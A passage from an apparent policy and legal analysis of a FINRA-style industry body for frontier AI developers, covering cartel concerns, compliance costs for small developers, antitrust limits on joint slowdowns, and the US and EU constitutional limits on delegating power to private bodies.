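Large brokers can't fill FINRA's board because firms with 150 or fewer registered brokers elect three of its ten industry governors, as many as the largest firms elect. An AI body with five members, all very large companies, would have no small firms to reserve seats for.

The votes in a five-member body might not be independent. Google competes with Anthropic but owns part of it, and Microsoft trains its own models but owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. If those four companies and Meta were the members, they could vote as three blocs: Google with Anthropic, Microsoft with OpenAI, and Meta alone.

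Funding would be just as concentrated. The average FINRA member pays about 0.03 percent of the fees, although the biggest brokers pay far more. If an AI body raised a $200 million annual budget by charging members in proportion to revenue, a member with 40 percent of their combined revenue would pay $80 million a year. That member could threaten to withhold the money during a dispute or, if membership were voluntary, to leave.

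Members of a small body can also be too eager to punish each other. When FINRA expels a broker, most other firms hardly notice. If an AI body kept one developer's new model off the market for two months, each of the other four could gain millions of customers. Thomas considers this an advantage because members who want their rivals scrutinized will push the body to enforce its rules. But they would push just as hard even when the case was weak, and a developer with no allies on the board would be an easy target. The NASD showed the same bias when it pursued small-order traders and left its dealers' pricing alone.

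### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the best-known version of this complaint on September 13, 2026. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading labs' plans "a cartel by any other name". He objects that a few companies want to write the safety rules for everyone, decide how fast the technology advances, and get an exception from competition law to do it.

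Gomez's main precedent is bond ratings. In 1975 the SEC designated three agencies whose ratings would count under its capital rules, and it never published criteria for joining them. Gomez says there were still only three 25 years later, and that they went on to give subprime mortgage securities top ratings. He leaves out that the SEC approved four more agencies during those years, all of which eventually merged into Fitch. Ratings also got worse when Fitch won business from the other two. The SEC's unwritten criteria did keep rivals out, but more rivals would not have made the agencies rate honestly while issuers were paying them.

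Cohere has a commercial interest in the argument. It will be worth about $20 billion when combined with Aleph Alpha, the German company it agreed to buy in April, according to Fortune (2026), while BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* put Anthropic's latest valuation at $965 billion in July. However, Gomez told a Toronto conference that solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry, so he isn't arguing against all rules (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

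If the leading labs only agreed to pause for six months, Cohere would probably benefit, because it would have time to catch up. An ordinary cartel cuts output to raise prices, and it fails if outsiders can sell more. The word "cartel" fits much better if the same labs also write rules that keep outsiders from catching up, so whether it fits depends largely on how much those rules would cost a small company.

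### What compliance costs a small developer

Testing a model for biological risks costs roughly the same whether its developer has 100 employees or 5,000. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would therefore "strangle new companies in the cradle" while established ones could easily afford it.

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume that each developer needs $7 million of outside tests a year and $3 million of staff time to deal with the body. In the last row, a levy of 0.1 percent of every developer's budget pays for the tests.

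| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Cost if each pays for its own tests | $10 million (0.05%) | $10 million (5%) |
| Cost if a levy pays for the tests | $23 million (about 0.12%) | $3.2 million (1.6%) |

The burden of testing is 100 times as heavy for the small developer as for the large one when each pays for its own tests, and about 14 times as heavy with the levy.

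The small developer in the table is about as small as a company can be and still exceed the usual American threshold of 10^26 operations. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, training a model of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Taking part would cost the small developer $10 million, or 7 percent of the training run, which is annoying but wouldn't keep it out of the market. Thomas thinks the costs of taking part are trivial next to the cost of training, which is true for the large developer.

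The costs could rise a lot, though. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, which equals the small developer's whole budget. If a standards body came to expect every developer to spend that much on evaluation, only the largest labs could afford it.

### Who sets the threshold

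The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small companies. Hoefer would cover only developers of frontier models, leaving out startups that use someone else's model and researchers who experiment with open ones. That answers most of the complaint for now, but it will become less convincing as training gets cheaper, because a fixed computing threshold will then cover smaller companies. In August 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the cost of building a competitive model already appeared to be falling (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

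Exempting companies for being small also makes little sense if their models are dangerous. A 60-person lab whose model can help a novice make a pathogen needs oversight as much as Google does. That is the case for replacing the computing threshold with a test of what a model can do, but whoever writes the test gains some power over competitors. For example, a body could take safety filters into account when scoring models. A company that runs its model on its own servers could then pass, while a developer that lets people download its model could fail because users can remove the filters. There may be a good safety reason for that result, but it would also benefit the first company.

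Incumbents might sometimes prefer a high threshold, such as one just above their own cheaper models. But they shouldn't set the threshold, whether they prefer it high or low. Thomas and Hoefer would both take that decision away from the members, whereas the founders of the planned Standards Authority would set the benchmarks themselves.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

A developer of open-weight models can't monitor how people use them or recall one that turns out to be dangerous. A rule requiring monitoring after release would exclude such a developer even if compliance were free.

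The big labs don't all have the same interest in open-weight models. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Cohere were among 77 signatories of a July letter defending them (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley's defence of open AI models*). BetaKit named Anthropic as the one major exception. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so any rule about open models also affects foreign competition.

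If the rules covered only American developers, a bank could replace a tested American model with a cheaper, untested foreign one. Careful developers would lose sales, and the public would be no safer. Thomas would therefore bind foreign developers to the rules without giving them a vote. Thomas compares them to foreign companies that list shares in New York under rules they had no part in writing. But since 2007 the SEC has let those companies use international accounting standards instead of FASB's, so they have more choice than the comparison suggests.

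The security argument against giving foreign developers a vote is also much stronger for some countries than for others. Congress would not let a Chinese company help design tests of American hacking tools, but Canada is a close intelligence ally. Under Thomas's design, if the Canadian company Cohere trained a model above the threshold, it would have to obey a board elected partly by its American competitors and could not vote for any of the governors. Allied developers could at least vote on rules that involve no secrets, such as reporting deadlines.

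Thomas's proposal would better protect open-weight developers. The government supervisor would set the rules for open-weight models, so members that sell closed models couldn't write those rules. The government would also pay for the first round of tests, and whoever submitted a model that failed would pay to retest a corrected version. For the long run, Thomas and Google favor having each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' results. That could work between the United States and Britain, which already has good testers, but it is hard to imagine with China.

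### Joint standards and joint slowdowns

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend them by offering a justification.

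A shared safety test would normally fall under the rule of reason. If five labs agree on how to measure how much a model helps a novice biologist, and each still decides for itself what to release, customers can compare products and no lab has cut output.

Members can use a standard against a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld its victory, worth $3.8 million before damages were automatically tripled. The association had more than 30,000 members, so a large membership does not always prevent such abuse. The lawsuit took years, and a small AI developer might not survive that long.

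A joint slowdown is much riskier for the companies. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could see it as a plain agreement to limit output. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous for an industry.

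A lab that pauses on its own hasn't made an agreement that could be illegal. Felstead notes that the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Each lab could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would test the labs' models and trigger pauses. This arrangement would be easier to defend legally, but one lab's failed test could still stop another lab's work.

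Existing law offers labs partial protection from antitrust liability, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses if the ventures notify the government. The Act would help labs that share the cost of safety research, but probably not labs that only agree to delay releasing models.

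### Amodei's request for a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). But Holland & Knight notes that he also suggested limits on training compute and on using AI to improve AI, which are two of the main ways the labs compete.

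Three days later, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He reasoned that the regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate. That combination makes Gomez's charge plausible and is a good reason to be suspicious of a broad exemption. It is a weaker argument against letting labs warn one another about a dangerous model, because such warnings don't keep anyone out.

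OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a pact to slow development. Lehane and Amodei could therefore both be right. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). Such a contract is much easier to defend than an agreement on release dates.

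Several antitrust officials have taken a similar view. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests building on a 2014 government statement that companies can generally share technical information about cyberattacks, but warns that the statement doesn't settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development.

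New guidance would help because the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and didn't request comments on replacements until February 2026 (Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026)). But guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk (Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026)). The case looks difficult to win on those statements alone, since praising an essay isn't obviously a commitment to delay a particular model. Still, the lawsuit gives other executives a reason not to ask publicly whether their plans are legal.

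Congress could remove much of the uncertainty. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. The exemption is narrow enough to do little harm to competition, but it wouldn't cover a slowdown. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution for a slowdown is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits. Cohere would also have a chance to object to a law before it took effect.

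### Which remedies would help

An independent majority on the board would help most in disputes over particular models, since independent governors gain nothing when a developer loses customers. But under Thomas's design, the industry governors could block candidates for the independent seats, so a newcomer might face a board that its established rivals had helped choose.

Electing the industry seats would make little difference at first, because with five members and five seats, every member could have one under any voting system. With nine members and five seats, a bloc of five could win every seat under ordinary majority voting. Cumulative voting would be fairer. Each member would have five votes and could give them all to one candidate, so any two members working together could be sure of a seat.

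Having the supervisor set the threshold is more valuable because it also protects companies that aren't members yet. The large labs would still lobby the supervisor, so it should have to publish its reasons for the threshold and the test results it relied on.

A levy on computing providers would make it harder for a member to withhold money during a dispute. It would help small developers only if it also paid for their tests, as in the table. Otherwise they would pay the levy through higher computing prices and also pay for the tests.

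Hoefer also proposes that any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renews it, and that the body be required to prove it has not become a cartel for the largest labs. Congress could check this by comparing approval times for newcomers' first models with those for the founding members' models.

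## Whether the law allows a private body to hold these powers

A 1935 law let the largest American coal companies, by agreement with their miners, set hours and wages for smaller competitors. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), and its reasoning still limits any plan to give an industry body power over AI developers. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may get help from private parties but may not give them unsupervised governmental power.

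The doctrine affects compulsory bodies, such as the one Mark Thomas proposes, but not the planned Standards Authority as long as membership is voluntary, because the Authority would hold no power from Congress.

### Who has the last word on rules

Under the coal law, maximum hours bound the rest of the industry once producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal had agreed on them with representatives of most of their miners. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the companies that made the rules often had interests opposed to those of the companies that had to obey them.

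Congress tried again with a new version of the law, in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

The latest Supreme Court ruling on this question, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what telecom companies pay. Challengers said the FCC rubber-stamped the estimates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the Court considered the agency's approval sufficient, "regardless of how freely given", because the estimates could not take effect without it.

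That would help an agency with few experts, such as CAISI, which could approve a private body's tests without redoing all the work. But the FCC also appointed the nonprofit's board, and the nonprofit made no policy. A body that decides how much help an AI model may give with a pathogen would make a great deal of policy, so a court might examine more closely how its supervisor reviewed the decision.

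### The horseracing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission. More than 400 Thoroughbreds had died of racing injuries in the United States the year before, according to SCOTUSblog.

At first the FTC could check only whether the authority's rules were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC lacked this power. Congress quickly amended the law to let the FTC change or repeal the authority's rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both accept the amended rule-writing system.

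Courts disagree about enforcement. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit unanimously upheld the federal horseracing safety law again (Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025)). It relied on the Federal Trade Commission's power to review every penalty afresh, and on the possibility that the commission could use its own rules to restrain the horseracing authority's investigators.

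Six months later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026). The authority could investigate, search, charge and fine people before the FTC had any say, and penalties took effect at once unless the FTC or an administrative judge suspended them. In one case, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in a trailer. The authority gave the vet a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. The court compared the arrangement to letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later.

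The court's concern about settlements is reasonable, because the FTC never reviews the case of someone who settles for a reduced fine. Its refusal to let the FTC fix the problem by rule seems less convincing, since the law gives the FTC broad power to change the authority's rules. The challengers had to show that the law was invalid in every application, yet the FTC could have required its own approval before any search.

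The Supreme Court may settle the disagreement. Parties in both cases have petitioned it, and so has the federal government, which defends the law. The petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why FINRA is in a stronger position

The Fifth Circuit distinguished the horseracing authority from FINRA but expressly gave no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. The table shows the court's comparison alongside Thomas's July design for AI.

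| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the horseracing authority | Thomas's supervisor over the AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the body's rules | Yes | Yes | Yes, on subjects listed in the statute |
| Investigate and punish members itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Review the body's penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove board members | For cause | No | No |
| End or punish the body's role | Can revoke it | No | Can penalize the body |

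FINRA's legal position is not entirely secure either. In 2024, the appeals court in Washington relied on the private nondelegation doctrine to bar FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business before a later review could help it. The court let FINRA continue its case against Alpine, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

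A private body can draft binding rules if a public agency must approve them before they take effect and can reject or change them on policy grounds. For enforcement, the safest reading of the cases is that the agency must also be able to bring or stop an enforcement action itself, and must review any serious penalty before it takes effect. The Sixth Circuit would accept less agency control over enforcement, but a body that operates nationwide has to plan for the stricter Fifth Circuit, because a developer could probably sue in Texas.

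### Three decisions about a model

Suppose the AI body finds that a model fails its biological-weapons test and keeps it off the market while the developer appeals to the supervisor. Of the three examples, this is the most likely to lose in court, because the model could be obsolete before the appeal ended. The body could reply that Alpine faced the loss of its whole business, while the developer can still sell its older models. A safer statute would treat the body's finding as a recommendation and have the supervisor issue any order to withhold the model, within perhaps ten days.

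Suppose the body fines the developer $5 million for skipping a test. The Sixth Circuit would probably allow the fine if the supervisor could reconsider the whole case. The Fifth Circuit might not, but the fine would be easier to defend if the developer owed nothing until the supervisor had ruled. FINRA already puts most fines on hold during an appeal to the SEC. It can't sue in federal court to collect them, but it can suspend a member that doesn't pay.

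The developer might also demand a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC can't use its own judges to impose fines for securities fraud, because the defendant has a right to a jury trial. A Florida horse trainer made a similar claim against doping sanctions in October 2026 (Minsky, 2026, *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*). Having the government impose the fine might not avoid this problem, because *Jarkesy* concerned a public agency.

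The easiest case is a body that publishes a testing standard, which an agency with power to regulate then adopts after public comment. Until then the standard binds nobody. But an agency that adopted "the latest version" in advance would let the body set future rules that the agency had never read. Thomas's April idea of letting new benchmarks take effect immediately carries a similar risk. His July article would require the supervisor to approve all new rules, which is slower but much safer.

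The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers fit the doctrine well, because they only report a danger and the commerce secretary decides whether to suspend the model.

Even with good supervision, a developer could object that its competitors were judging it, which *Carter Coal* forbids. This objection failed against the horseracing authority because the law bars people with a financial interest in the horses from its board. Thomas's board would include people from rival labs, and it would hear appeals before the supervisor did. The simplest remedy is to keep industry governors out of individual cases.

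### The claim that FINRA itself is unconstitutional

The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, thinks better supervision wouldn't make an AI version of FINRA lawful. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, its lawyer Zac Morgan (2026) wrote that "the presidency can't be privatized". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) makes the fuller argument in a brief it filed in July for William Kielczewski, a broker who is challenging a FINRA penalty.

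The brief argues that FINRA is effectively a government agency with executive powers, because Congress requires it to enforce federal law, the SEC can rewrite any of its rules, and FINRA can end a broker's career. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires people who exercise significant executive power to be officers appointed by the president with the Senate's consent. For lower-ranking officers, Congress can allow the president alone, a court or the head of a department to make the appointment. FINRA appoints its own officers. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the SEC's administrative judges were officers, and a judge in the Alpine case called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of them.

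The foundation also argues that if FINRA is lawful, Congress could replace the FTC with a private "Federal Trade Corporation" that could shut companies out of interstate commerce without the usual constitutional protections. In National Law Review's *NCLA Asks Supreme Court to Stop FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime*, the president of the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which backed Alpine, similarly complained that FINRA claims to be private when the Constitution's limits come up and then wields governmental power.

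The best reply comes from the same Fifth Circuit decision that rejected the horseracing authority's enforcement powers. The court held that the Appointments Clause did not apply to the authority's directors because the authority was private. It applied the test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), which treated Amtrak as part of the government because Congress had created it by special law, for public purposes, and kept permanent control over most of its board. The authority, by contrast, had incorporated itself in Delaware shortly before the law passed, and it chooses its own directors. The court added that Congress still couldn't avoid constitutional limits by using a private company, because the private nondelegation doctrine would require an agency to supervise it.

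Critics find this too formal. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that courts should look at the power a person holds, whatever the organization calls itself. The objection is sensible, since it seems odd for a constitutional question to depend so much on who incorporated the organization. One of the petitions to the Supreme Court raises the issue. The website Supreme Court Report, which estimates the chance that the justices will take each case, gave this petition 28 percent, against 4.1 percent for a typical case of its kind.

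Under the *Lebron* test, how Congress set up an AI body would matter a lot. Thomas suggests the statute might name the first independent governors, which would make the body look more like Amtrak. Congress could lower the risk by recognizing a body that developers had already founded, such as the Standards Authority, and letting a private committee choose its governors.

Even if the foundation won, an AI body might still be possible. The PCAOB, which oversees company auditors, is a nonprofit by statute, but the SEC appoints its members. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government, struck down the limits on removing its members, and let it keep operating. Congress could likewise require the supervisor to appoint an AI body's governors and hearing officers. The body could keep its industry funding and specialist staff, but it would lose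 much of its independence.

### What the Slaughter decision does to independence

That independence became more attractive in June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. By six votes to three, the Court held that the president can fire FTC commissioners without giving a reason, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect them. It reasoned that an agency uses the president's power when it applies a law to private parties, whether by issuing regulations, deciding cases or suing. The Congressional Research Service expects the leaders of dozens of agencies to lose their protection (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). On the same day, the Court kept that protection for the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's distinct history.

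As Thomas says, the president couldn't fire a private board's members. But the president could fire the head of the supervising agency, appoint someone more obedient, and have that person reject the body's rules or overturn its findings. The board could make such interference more visible by publishing its recommendations, but it couldn't prevent it.

Giving the board enough power to resist the supervisor would create a legal problem whether a court considers the board private or governmental. A private board must remain subordinate to an agency that answers to the president. If the board is governmental, its leaders are probably officers, and any limit on removing them would be vulnerable under the reasoning in *Slaughter*.

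Thomas's rule that only the board can remove its members is risky because the Fifth Circuit counted the horseracing authority's sole control over its own board against it. The same court counted the SEC's power to remove FINRA's governors for cause in FINRA's favor. Giving the AI supervisor that removal power would reduce the private body's independence only slightly if the statute defined cause narrowly, for example as bribery or neglect of duty.

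Congress could also restrain the supervisor through procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and suggests requiring a supermajority vote before a commission can act. A commission that needed four of five votes to overturn a safety finding would be harder to misuse than a single official. But the president could fire the dissenters, and a supermajority rule would also delay action in an emergency.

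### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits what a law can force a developer to publish. Courts are most lenient when the government requires a company to state purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own product or service. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), such a requirement only has to be reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome. Courts are usually much stricter when a company has to express an opinion or repeat the government's message.

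In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down part of an SEC rule on minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. That part required companies to say that some products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", and the court considered this a confession of moral responsibility for the war. The dispute over factual labels continues, and on December 2, 2026, Fifth Circuit judges told Texas's lawyers that a law requiring warnings about certain food ingredients seemed "confusing and misleading" (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Asks If Texas Food Labeling Law Is 'Misleading'*).

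Courts would probably uphold a requirement to publish a test score, the testing method and the number of serious incidents. They might strike down a requirement to call a model "unsafe" because it scored above 60 percent, since experts disagree about what such a score means. The state laws avoid much of this problem by letting developers describe their frameworks in their own words.

Required summaries of catastrophic risk are harder to defend because they include predictions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court for California and other western states blocked a requirement that online companies write reports on how their services might harm children, even though the reports would go only to the state. Keeping a report confidential therefore doesn't remove the legal problem. But the California law pushed companies to judge and restrict what children could read, while a report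 on whether a model can help build a weapon concerns the danger of the company's own product. That difference should make the AI laws easier to defend, although a developer could still argue that a forced prediction about an unproven danger isn't a fact.

### What officials can do under existing law

The government can use private standards without a new law as long as officials make the binding decisions. A 1995 statute already tells federal agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical. The government can also, as Thomas suggests, refuse to buy models from developers that don't follow a standard, because nobody has a right to a federal contract.

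An executive order could not create a full equivalent of FINRA. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency can't hand its decisions to outsiders unless Congress has allowed it. CAISI also has no general power to regulate developers, so its approval of a private standard wouldn't make the standard binding. New York's AI office can issue regulations and might adopt parts of a private standard in them.

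States that want to give private bodies more power must also consider their own constitutions. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down, under the state constitution, the powers of a growers' foundation that charged cotton farmers for a program to kill boll weevils. California's failed SB 813 carried less constitutional risk because certification would have been voluntary for developers.

### Europe's Meroni doctrine

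The EU's limits on delegation come from a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a fund that made imported scrap cheaper for steelmakers and calculate what each steelmaker owed the fund. Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice annulled the decision to collect it.

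The court held that the High Authority couldn't give the bodies more freedom than it had itself, for example by excusing them from the duty to give reasons. The High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, under strict supervision, and not wide discretion to choose between competing policy goals, because delegating that discretion would move responsibility to people whom the treaty had not chosen.

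The court has since relaxed the doctrine somewhat for public agencies. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling, in which traders bet on falling prices, because the law set detailed conditions for a ban and required the agency to consult others. That ruling is less helpful to a private AI body, which lacks the agency's legal status and public accountability.

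The code of practice for general-purpose AI fits within these limits because outside experts only drafted it and the Commission enforces the underlying law. A private European body with FINRA's powers would be much harder to justify. It could measure how often a model's safeguards fail, but the Commission would have to decide what failure rate is acceptable.
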